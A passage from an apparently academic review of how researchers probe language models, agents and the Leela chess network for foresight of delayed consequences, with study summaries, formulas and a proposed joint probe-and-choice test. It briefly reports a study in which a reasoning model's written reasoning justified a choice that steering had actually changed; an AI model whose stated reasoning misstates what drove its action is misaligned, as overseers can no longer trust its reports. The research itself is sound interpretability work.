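Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. They count a model as planning only if it has a feature that promotes a specific later word, and if suppressing that feature removes the word and changes both the next token and at least one token in between. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, which they call improvisation.

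The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Just before it wrote the comma after the list's name, features were already promoting the "1" that would specify the second element eight tokens later. Suppressing these features made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the resulting program failed its test.

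These criteria are stricter than the ones Maar and colleagues used. A model that has chosen a rhyme sound but not a word, or whose plan affects the middle of the line but not the next token, would count as planning in their steering study but as improvising under these criteria.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried to predict a model's final answer while it was still writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought). Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small non-linear network that makes this prediction from the activations at each token. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7B model that they had trained on the study's tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. When the 7B model had one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, where chance is 0.5. After the last digit,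 this rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding probabilities were 0.51 and 0.94.

This is what we'd expect if the models can't do the task without writing out the steps. They did little better than chance when they had to answer immediately. A word like "accountant" is different because a model can retrieve it directly from the description. On questions about general knowledge and common sense, Tele-Lens detected some sign of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning, though its early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning.

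Tele-Lens also predicted how long the reasoning would be. It did well on the digit-counting task, but there the length depends on the number of digits in the prompt. It did much worse on a task about paths in a graph, where the length depends on a path the model has not yet traced.

These results suggest that the timing of the probe matters in a horizon test. An agent might have no representation of a loss when it starts reasoning but a clear one by the time it acts. If researchers probe only at the start, they could report a foresight limit that no longer applies when the agent acts.

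Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured foresight without relying on a probe. They trained small language models on artificial tasks and used another network to compress large blocks of activations into single codes. For the activations before the first output token, this meant reducing more than 100,000 numbers to one of 256 codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the code A for these early activations and the code B for the model's state at a later token:

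I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the codes are independent. If there are two equally likely codes and A always determines B, it is one bit (with logarithms to base 2).

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. When the models searched for a path through a graph, the mutual information stayed high for later steps. With short paths, the early activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, perhaps because the model worked backward from the goal. The planning horizon therefore depended on the task, even for networks of the same design.

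Each graph also had a second correct path and a decoy that did not reach the goal. Models with standard training had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. By contrast, Sion failed to decode the rejected branch in a large language model. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their models on millions of similar graphs, and the unused path was as good as the chosen one. Because the unused path ended at the goal and the decoy did not, the difference in information between them could also partly come from the models recognizing which nodes are next to the goal.

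Their own probes were inconclusive. On the grammar task, one probe did clearly better than chance only on the next token, and another had similar errors at every distance. They argue that a probe's error depends on how variable its target is as well as on how much information the activations contain. For instance, a probe can predict a constant perfectly without learning anything from the activations. Comparing the probe with a baseline solves part of this problem. The mutual-information method is also limited for a combined test because it averages over many items, so it can't show whether the network represented the consequence on a particular neglected item. Nor does it intervene on the network to test whether the information was used.

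The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Models seem to prepare further ahead when the prompt fixes the later word or they can retrieve it in one step than when they have to calculate it through many steps. An agent in a horizon test will often have to calculate future losses through many steps, so long-range planning of rhymes is weak evidence that the agent foresees those losses.

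### Predicting an attribute of a response

Some probes predict a property of the whole response rather than a particular word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* repeated a 2025 experiment of this kind by Dong and colleagues. The researchers gave a model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would choose. In Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer.

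The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in less than 10% of cases and usually kept its original choice. It may have kept relevant information at other tokens, but the information the probe found at this one had little effect.

A probe can predict an attribute that the model hasn't planned. If a story is set on a farm, some animals are more likely to appear, and a probe can predict the animal by detecting the setting. The setting can later lead the model to produce that animal without any earlier plan. There is also little need to plan the animal in advance. In one story the model wrote "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

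A probe trained to predict whether an agent's task will end in a loss could likewise be detecting the task's difficulty, as may have happened with the value neurons described earlier. Its test items should therefore be about equally hard.

### From a planned word to an effect in the world

In all these studies, the later event is part of the model's own output. Even the plans researchers decode from a grid-world agent consist of its own future moves. A delayed consequence, by contrast, is the environment's response to a model's output.

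This removes one of the two tests for a plan. Changing a model's representation of "accountant" can change whether it writes the word, but changing an agent's representation of a failed backup does not by itself change whether the backup fails. Researchers can only test whether it changes what the agent does beforehand, which, as noted earlier, requires decisions other than the neglected ones.

A probe for the consequence also needs different training data. The locked-door design can also be used with a language-model agent. Suppose the agent frees disk space by deleting a temporary folder. In half of the test workspaces, this makes a backup fail four steps later because the backup needs a file from that folder. The agent can work this out from the configuration files. The researchers would train the probe on activations from before the delete command, labeled by whether the backup failed.

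Even if the command is the same in every case, the probe could succeed by detecting a sentence the agent plans to write, such as "the backup will fail". Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on cases where the agent never mentions the backup. A similar problem arises if a failed backup produces an error message that the agent later reads. A model trained on records of such tasks may have learned to predict that message, just as it predicts other text. This would be a kind of foresight, since the message comes from the environment, but a probe that relies on it might miss failures that produce no message. The test set should therefore include backups that fail silently.

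## Scoring the probe and the choice on the same decisions

In the backup example, the researcher has a probe that predicts whether deleting the folder will make the backup fail, and a record of whether the agent deleted it. The joint test uses both for the same decision. If the agent deletes the folder, the probe's output at that moment is evidence of whether the agent foresaw the failure.

### Sorting decisions into four cells

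Before running the test, the researcher chooses the items, the layer and position to probe, and the threshold score at which the probe counts as having detected the delayed loss. Choosing the threshold afterwards would make it too easy to get the expected answer. In every item, option A is better for an agent that ignores the loss, and option B is better for one that counts it in full. A program saves the agent's activations before the agent acts, then records which option it takes. The agent has neglected the loss if it takes A and heeded it if it takes B.

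An agent may also choose B for an unrelated reason, such as a habit of choosing the second option. Each item therefore needs a matching version in which the loss never happens and A is the better choice. If the agent chooses B in both versions, it isn't responding to the loss, and the researcher excludes the item.

Language models often sample their answers, so a model might choose A in six runs of an item and B in four. The researcher should then score each run separately. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in all ten runs because the prompt is the same, so only activations from later in the run can help explain why the choices differ.

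| Probe result | Choice | Reading it supports | What would count against this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented | Heeded | The agent foresaw the loss and avoided it | Erasing the representation leaves the choice unchanged |
| Represented | Neglected | A preference limit, if only the delay explains the neglect | The agent accepts the same loss when it comes immediately |
| Not represented | Neglected | A foresight limit | A better probe finds the loss, or the agent still takes A when the prompt states it |
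| Not represented | Heeded | The agent followed a general rule without computing the loss | The agent still avoids the loss on new items where the rule would lead to it |

The last row also tests the probe. An agent that takes B when the door locks and A when it doesn't must have detected some difference between the two versions. If the probe misses many of these cases and no simple rule explains the agent's choices, the probe probably misses losses on neglected items too.

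A model can represent a loss and neglect it for reasons other than a preference, which a later section compares. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to judge whether candidate answers were valid. It answered yes on all 1,200 trials and was right on half, while a probe on its activations was right on 89.8% of the same trials. Most of the model's errors would fall in the second row, but a model that always says yes isn't weighing anything. Some of the probe's success came from the wording of the candidates. In a larger set, a probe given only the candidates reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full probe.

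The second row also requires that the decoded fact be enough to determine the right choice. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gives a way to check this. The study asked 18 systems factual questions about an agent's situation, such as whether its last action had succeeded, and separately asked them to choose the next action. The answers can support a diagnosis only if the same action is correct in every situation that shares those answers. For instance, suppose that in two items A gains 3 points but locks the door, which leads to a loss of 10 points in the first item and 1 in the second. B is right in the first item and A in the second, although a probe for the lock gives the same result in both. An agent that wrongly takes A in the first item may know that the door will lock but not how large the loss will be.

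This check shows only that the facts would be enough for an agent that combined them correctly. On some of the generated items in that study, the facts determined the action. Some models answered every factual question correctly and chose perfectly from a list of the facts, but lost 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to choose from the full record of events.

### Why two averages are not enough

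Suppose an agent neglects the loss on 40% of items and a perfect probe detects it on 60%. The share of items that are both represented and neglected could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. It is 0 if all the detections are on items where the agent took the loss into account, which would mean it neglected only losses it had not represented. It is 40% if the detections include every neglected item. In general, if R is the represented share and N the neglected share, the overlap lies between max(0, R + N − 1) and min(R, N).

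Even these limits hold only if both averages come from the same items. If the researcher tests the probe on losses after two steps and the choices on losses after four, the averages do not limit the overlap at either delay.

The range can be wide. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked language models which tools a task would require and separately recorded which tools they used. On tasks that required none, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 27% of the time and used no tools 52% of the time. From these averages, the share of tasks on which it answered correctly but still used a tool could be anything from 0 to 27%. GPT-5's averages were 94% and 59%, which narrow the range to between 36% and 41%.

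Pairing the results solves this problem, but the paired counts still need a baseline. Li, Krishnan and Padman report that in the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Those percentages alone don't show whether misreading was a minor cause of errors, because they also depend on how often each system answered every question correctly. One of the six, JEV, did so in 83% of all situations, so about 83% of its errors would fall in those situations if they had nothing to do with misreading. The actual figure was 73%. JEV chose wrongly more often after misreading (38% of the time) than when its factual answers were all right (21%).

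A horizon test should likewise compare neglected items with heeded ones. The network may represent the loss in a high share of neglected items simply because it represents most losses. If that share is clearly lower than among heeded items of similar difficulty, limited foresight probably explains some of the neglect.

### Correcting for the probe's errors

In an invented example, the agent neglects the loss in 120 items and the probe detects it in 72 of them, or 60%. In calibration, the probe had a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. The formula from the section on building a probe gives an estimated represented share of

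p = (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) ≈ 0.64,

or about 77 of the 120 items. The standard error of the 60% figure is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120), or about 0.045. Dividing by 0.70 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.125, so a rough 95% interval for p runs from 52% to 77%.

This interval treats the hit and false-alarm rates as known exactly. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers and include the uncertainty in both error rates. In the notation used here, the variance is approximately

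[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + p²H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²,

where r is the share of the n neglected items in which the probe detects the loss. The hit rate H comes from m₁ calibration items and the false-alarm rate F from m₀. If the researcher measured each rate on 40 items, the interval widens to between 47% and 81%.

Several items may also come from the same board or workspace, which makes them less informative than independent items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole scientific papers 10,000 times, and a researcher running a horizon test could resample whole boards in the same way. The paper also reports the hit rate and the rate of correct negatives.

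The correction applies to the group, but it also shows how far to trust individual results. In the example, about 66 of the 72 detections would be correct and 6 would be false alarms. The network would still have represented the loss in about 12 of the 48 items without a detection. For follow-up experiments on represented losses, the researcher should therefore choose items with a detection and expect a few false alarms among them.

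The hit rate is the least certain number. The researcher measured it on losses that the agent took into account, but representations may be weaker when the agent neglects the loss. For example, the representation of "accountant" was weaker when Qwen-3 models chose the wrong article. The table shows how the estimate changes if the hit rate is lower on neglected items and everything else stays the same.

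| Hit rate on neglected items | Estimated represented share | Items out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 64% | 77 |
| 75% | 75% | 90 |
| 65% | 90% | 108 |
| 60% | 100% | 120 |

If the true hit rate is 65%, a researcher who assumes 85% will attribute about 43 items to limited foresight when the right number is about 12. The researcher can use the twins without a loss to remeasure the false-alarm rate at the same delay, but can't check the hit rate this way, because nobody knows which neglected losses the network represented. The researcher can measure the hit rate at one, two and three steps on items where the agent heeds the loss. If the hit rate falls with delay, the estimate for a four-step loss should be a range based on lower hit rates.

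*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying error rates from one group to another can bias the results. In one comparison, this bias made the better model look worse. The bias grows as the difference between the judge's hit and false-alarm rates shrinks. When a language model graded biology answers, that difference was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

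The formula can also produce impossible values. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative when the detection rate is below the false-alarm rate. An estimate above 100% means that the assumed rates are wrong or the sample is too small. In the example, a hit rate below 60% would produce such an estimate.

A very insensitive probe can't support any useful estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses an automated check that catches about a fifth of the defects in conversations with customer-service agents. If such a check flags 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is about 50%. If it flags none, the formula gives zero, but the true rate could still be substantial. Similarly, if a probe with a 20% hit rate detects nothing on a few neglected items, that is hardly evidence of limited foresight.

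### A grid-world test of GPT-OSS-20B

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closest to a full joint test. It studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model reads a grid as text, with the walls, the goal and its own position marked, and chooses one move at a time. The researchers made 300 grids, ranging in size from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and in layout from open floors to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each.

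The model made fewer optimal moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. But a useless key distracted it. In a grid with a key and no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key.

The researchers then decoded a map of each grid from the model's activations before it began reasoning. For each cell, a small neural network predicted whether it contained a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. The network labeled several neighboring cells as the goal or the agent, so the researchers kept only the most likely cell for each. They calculated the best moves on this map and compared them with the model's move.

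On average across grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial fraction of failures came from an inaccurate internal picture rather than a failure to pursue the goal. These moves resemble the "not represented, neglected" cell because the model seems to have acted sensibly on wrong information. The remaining 42%, which were wrong on both maps, could reflect poor planning or an inaccurate probe, so they don't show that the model knew the right move and rejected it.

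The 57.9% figure is harder to interpret because the study doesn't report a chance baseline. If the goal is diagonally away on an open floor, two of the four moves are on a shortest route, so a random move could look right fairly often on a mistaken map. Comparing each wrong move with a map decoded from another grid of the same size and wall density would show how often this happens.

Some of the errors in the decoded maps also seem to come from the probe rather than the model. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest. The model is unlikely to have made that many correct moves by luck, so it probably had better information than the probe recovered. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves, but this also gave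 any move more chances to count as right.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a different pattern in games with hidden information, using models that included GPT-OSS-20B. Just before each action, they decoded facts such as the opponent's strategy. They calculated that acting optimally on these facts would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. Much of the problem in those games arose after the information was decodable, partly from a bias toward one action letter. However, they trained their probes to extract the most accurate estimate from the activations, which may be better than the estimate the model could use.

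### When to probe

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before each move, so the researchers could probe the model before and after it reasoned. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after.

To decode plans, the researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves at once. A decoder that predicted one move at a time could use its first few predictions to guess the rest, even if the model had planned only those first moves. They counted a prediction of a given length as correct only if every move in it was right.

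The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning and 41.5% of the time from activations before it. The activations after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For longer sequences, the activations before reasoning did better, with 7.3% of five-move sequences and 3.8% of seven-move sequences correct. Random guessing would get 0.1% of five-move sequences right, but this is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction.

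The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the wider environment toward the next action. This shift would suit the task. Before reasoning, the model may need any part of the grid. Afterwards it only has to output one move, and it receives the grid again before the next, so it has little need to retain the rest of the route. The longer plans may also partly reflect the map, since a decoder that can roughly locate the agent and goal can guess the general direction of later moves.

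In a horizon test, a probe applied only after reasoning might miss a loss that the model represented earlier. Probing only before reasoning can also miss a loss, because the model may not work it out until it writes. The models that Xu and colleagues tested on digit counting worked out their answers only as they wrote.

Probing during the reasoning is harder to interpret because the probe may detect the model's next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. A probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 96.6% of the time, but a probe for its final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. In the backup example, a probe could likewise detect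 a planned sentence about the failure.

This doesn't always happen. With a different model, task and type of probe, Han and colleagues could decode the final answer much better than the next candidate. They tried to find out which difference was responsible, but one of their probes didn't train reliably.

A model may also make its choice before it represents the consequence. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) decoded a reasoning model's decision about whether to call a tool before the model produced its answer, and in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Steering that signal changed the model's behavior in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When it did, the written reasoning often justified the new choice. If an agent has decided to delete the folder by the end of the prompt and works out the backup failure only later, a probe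 just before the action will find the failure represented. The agent may have neglected the failure because it worked it out too late to affect the choice.

It therefore makes sense to save activations at the end of the prompt, at several points during reasoning and just before the action. At each point, the researcher can use one probe for the loss and another for the choice, and measure their error rates separately. If the choice is already decodable when the loss first appears, a preference limit is a less convincing explanation. The researcher should then let the agent reconsider, for example by prompting it to choose again after its reasoning.

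### Failed patching and the missing delay

The grid-world researchers also tested whether changing GPT-OSS-20B's activations would change its move. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct move, and kept only pairs in which the model solved both grids. They then patched activations from one grid into the other at one of three layers. They tried patching at the tokens for the whole grid, at those for the changed cells, and at the positions before and after reasoning where they had probed.

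None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the move. Patching all layers at once changed it, whether at the grid tokens or just before the output. In a control where both grids had the same correct move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so patching itself did not disrupt the model.

A probe could recover a map from a single layer, but replacing the activations at that layer did not redirect the model. The model may hold other copies of the information, or it may rely on something the probe did not detect. Patching every layer at the grid tokens doesn't resolve this, because that is much like giving the model a different grid. The 57.9% figure therefore shows agreement between the model's moves and its decoded maps, but not that the maps caused the moves.

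The study also examines whether the model pursues the goal in its instructions, which is not what a horizon test measures. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure this property objectively. A wrong move usually wastes a few steps and brings no early gain, and the researchers did not vary the delay of any consequence. The useless key comes closest to a temptation, but the instructions give it no value of its own. To adapt the grid, a researcher could replace the key with a coin worth 3 points and put it in a room whose door locks some steps after the agent enters, cutting the agent off from the goal. The number of steps before the door locks would be the delay, and the probe would have to predict the lock rather than the contents of each cell.

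## A chess network that finds the winning line and plays another move

Leela, the chess network described earlier, makes thousands of decisions that a joint test could class as represented but neglected. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied what they call forgotten puzzles, where the winning move is the network's first choice partway through the computation but not in the final output. Most of the evidence suggests that this happens for some reason other than Leela foreseeing the win and giving it too little weight because it comes late.

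### Reading a move from each layer

To find forgotten puzzles, the researchers had to know which move the network favored after each layer. They used the logit lens, a method first developed for language models. A language model multiplies its last layer's activations by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to the activations h after an earlier layer ℓ:

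p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm rescales the activations as the model does just before its output. The result estimates what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

The lens has to be modified for Leela because the network rescales its activations inside every layer. Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities. This required no additional training. Some versions of the lens are trained to translate each layer's activations into the final output, but that training penalizes the disagreements between a layer and the final output that define a forgotten puzzle.

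The lens has known weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that middle layers may organize information differently from the output layer, and that the lens, like a probe, doesn't show what the network uses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top guesses in the early layers of language models were mostly uncommon tokens, probably because most tokens are uncommon. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that a model can rely on information that never appears among the top guesses.

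In Leela, the readings at least produce sensible chess. When the researchers had the layers play against each other, the Elo rating rose from 351 before the first layer to between about 1,000 and 1,100 in the middle layers, then to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14, so the last layer adds about 600 points. Its changes therefore usually improve the choice of move.

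### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as the earlier study had, keeping only those with a line of at least three moves and excluding those with an immediate checkmate. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the correct first move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves, which suggests that it can follow the line once it has begun.

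This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, so it forgot about three for every eight it solved.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. According to the chess engine Stockfish, every other move leaves Black more than four pawns behind. The table shows the probability of this move and of the two queen moves that overtook it.

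| After layer | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override mainly to the feed-forward part of the last layer. Between layer 13 and the output, the median probability of the correct move fell from 0.26 to 0.16 in forgotten puzzles and rose from 0.47 to 0.80 in solved ones.

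The last layer doesn't account for every case, however. The correct move still ranked first after layer 13 in only 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, or 44%. In the others, it had already dropped from first place. In some of those, an early layer may have favored the correct move for a poor reason.

### Repeating the lookahead tests

The researchers repeated the three tests from the earlier study to see whether Leela still looks ahead in puzzles where it finds the correct move but plays another. They could measure effects on the correct move because Leela still gives it some probability.

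The first test was activation patching. As in solved puzzles, patching the squares where the first and third moves land had much larger effects than patching other squares. The researchers counted lookahead as present if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this measure, lookahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

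For the second test, they zeroed the single attention weight in layer 12 that links the third move's target to the first move's target. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the example above, it reduced the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

In the third test, a probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the gap probably reflects harder positions rather than weaker lookahead. Because Leela had chosen a different first move, the researchers gave the probe the target square of the correct one. The 79% therefore measures how well the probe can find the continuation when it is given that square.

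These tests show that information about the third move supports the correct first move, but not that the first move ranked highest in the middle layers because of lookahead. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that favored such moves would often rank the correct move highest.

To test this, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the same attention weight and read the favored move after layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles where lookahead was present and the correct move ranked first after that layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Zeroing a similar weight in a layer-13 head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. The test doesn't show whether the rest of the solutions depended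 on lookahead, so not all 8,648 puzzles are confirmed cases of foresight.

### A learned leaning toward safe play

In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the move Leela plays instead of the solution is quiet, meaning it is not a capture, check or sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers favor safe play, a tendency Leela learned from ordinary games. Caution is right on average because a sacrifice in an ordinary position often just loses a piece, but the winning move in a puzzle often looks reckless.

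They tested this idea with scores from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine whose handwritten formula has separate terms for features such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated how much its favored moves would change a feature c:

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) [c(after m) − c(now)],

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m. If a layer gives 0.6 to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 0.4 to one that lowers it by 10, its score is 8. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favored threats against the opponent and an exposed enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

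The researchers steered the network to test whether this shift causes the forgetting. Using ordinary positions rather than puzzles, they calculated which change in the activations would most alter the network's final score for a feature, then added that change at all 64 squares. Steering worked best when it made Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats and was applied after layer 13.

This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half. With a single fixed strength, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved. The gain was substantially larger than the average for 50 random directions. After the researchers removed 53 forgotten puzzles that also appeared in the general set, the same setting recovered 71.7% of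 the rest.

Without steering, Leela fails every puzzle in the set that produced the 71.7% figure, so steering can only help there. The general set is a fairer test because it includes the new mistakes that steering causes. In that set, Leela with steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which the correct move had not ranked first at any layer. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making Leela play more boldly where a bold move happens to be right, rather than from letting it play a solution it had already found.

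The researchers checked whether the features work simply because they mark captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that were better at marking such moves tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But all four safety features steered better than this relationship predicted, though the one for the safety of Leela's own king did so only slightly.

Another experiment supports the override explanation more directly. Steering after layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set, but the correct move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in that move's log odds came in the last layer. Steering seems to have weakened the override without first producing a better solution.

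Sandmann and colleagues say they haven't worked out how the network implements the leaning. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one. They used Stockfish's features as stand-ins for whatever Leela computes, and analyzed only the position one move ahead. They also can't say whether the override is specific to chess or to networks that rescale their activations as Leela does.

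### Why discounting is a poor explanation

Refusing a sacrifice can look like impatience. A sacrifice gives up a piece now for something more valuable later, so an agent that discounted future gains steeply might well refuse it. Leela's training doesn't rule out such discounting, since a network can learn a preference its designers never intended.

A discount factor seems unlikely to explain these choices. It would reduce all outcomes at the same delay by the same proportion, so the most valuable outcomes should be the last to be rejected. Yet Leela also passes up checkmates. In one forgotten puzzle, a queen sacrifice forces mate on the next move. Leela gave the sacrifice a probability of 57.0% after layer 13 but only 36.0% in the output, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%. Leela also solves thousands of other puzzles with lines of three moves or more, many of which require a sacrifice. A discount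 steep enough to reject a mate on the next move should have caused errors on those puzzles as well.

A similar late override can happen when no future event is involved. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to trace where language models suppress the correct answer when counting characters. The correct count depends only on the prompt, so a delayed consequence can't explain the error.

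Further evidence comes from Leela's value head, the part of the network that outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss rather than move probabilities. When the researchers gave the network the positions that follow different moves, the value head favored the one after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, so the network clearly detects the win once the first move has been played.

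This comparison uses a different input from the one Leela had when choosing. At the puzzle position, the value head gave an average win probability of 21.6%, which rose to 75.6% after the correct move. Most of this jump comes from Leela's low probability of playing the correct move, 16.9% on average, so it is not strong evidence of discounting. The value head learned to predict results under Leela's own style of play, and weighting the win probability after each move by how likely Leela was to play it gives 23.0%, close to the 21.6% the value head predicted.

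The low figure could also mean that Leela represents the later moves without fully encoding, before it chooses, that they win. It would then resemble the agent in the locked-door example that predicts the lock but not the loss. However, the correct move's lead in the middle layers suggests that Leela had encoded some of the move's value.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked which moves Leela's training targets would have favored in these positions. The target for each move is the share of visits it receives in a search. When they ran this search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings, the correct move received 93.1% of visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. By the measure used in training, the output of layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was in 77.5% of puzzles. The search also includes a small bonus for shorter wins, which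 would favor a quick mate. The training targets therefore didn't favor the override in these positions, though training may still have produced the leaning by rewarding caution in other positions.

Leela's usual search can also correct the network's first choice. The table shows how often Leela played the correct move in forgotten puzzles with this search. The last column gives the results for the same engine using the move probabilities from layer 13.

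| Search limit (positions) | Normal network | Probabilities from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because the value head rates later positions as winning. Its success is only weak evidence against discounting in the network's first choice. The search averages later evaluations without discounting them for delay, so it could also correct a network that does discount.

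### Whether a leaning toward safety is a preference

Someone could reply that a leaning toward safety is a preference. People who turn down a good but risky bet are following their preferences, and Leela's last layers consistently favor some kinds of move over others. Steering changed how much weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, which is similar to changing a person's tolerance for risk.

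This is broadly fair, but a player who wanted safe results would usually choose differently in these puzzles. In one, through most of the network, Leela favored a rook sacrifice that wins the opponent's queen, but the output gave 53.0% to a king move and 31.6% to the sacrifice. The value head gave Leela a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 91.1% chance of losing after the safe-looking king move. Leela seems to have learned to favor features that usually accompany good results, even in positions where doing so leads to bad ones.

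A preference limit, as defined here, requires the network to give the win little weight because it is delayed, so this behavior doesn't qualify even if we call it a preference. The distinction affects what would fix the problem. Bringing the win one move closer should help a network that discounts delayed wins, but may do little for one that avoids the first move because it exposes a piece.

Sandmann and colleagues didn't vary the delay before the win separately from how dangerous the first move looked, so their case against discounting is indirect. A more direct test would pair puzzles that take equally long to win, one starting with a sacrifice and the other with a safe-looking move. If Leela represented the winning line but played another move mainly in the sacrifice puzzles, whatever the delay, its bias toward safety would explain the neglect. If it also did this more often in the safe-looking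 puzzles as the delay grew, discounting would become a serious candidate.

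## Language models that write down later consequences and ignore them

The chess network in the previous section outputs only moves and evaluations. A language model can also write out consequences before it acts, which provides a second source of evidence about which consequences the model represented. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, models write down a later consequence and then choose as if it made no difference.

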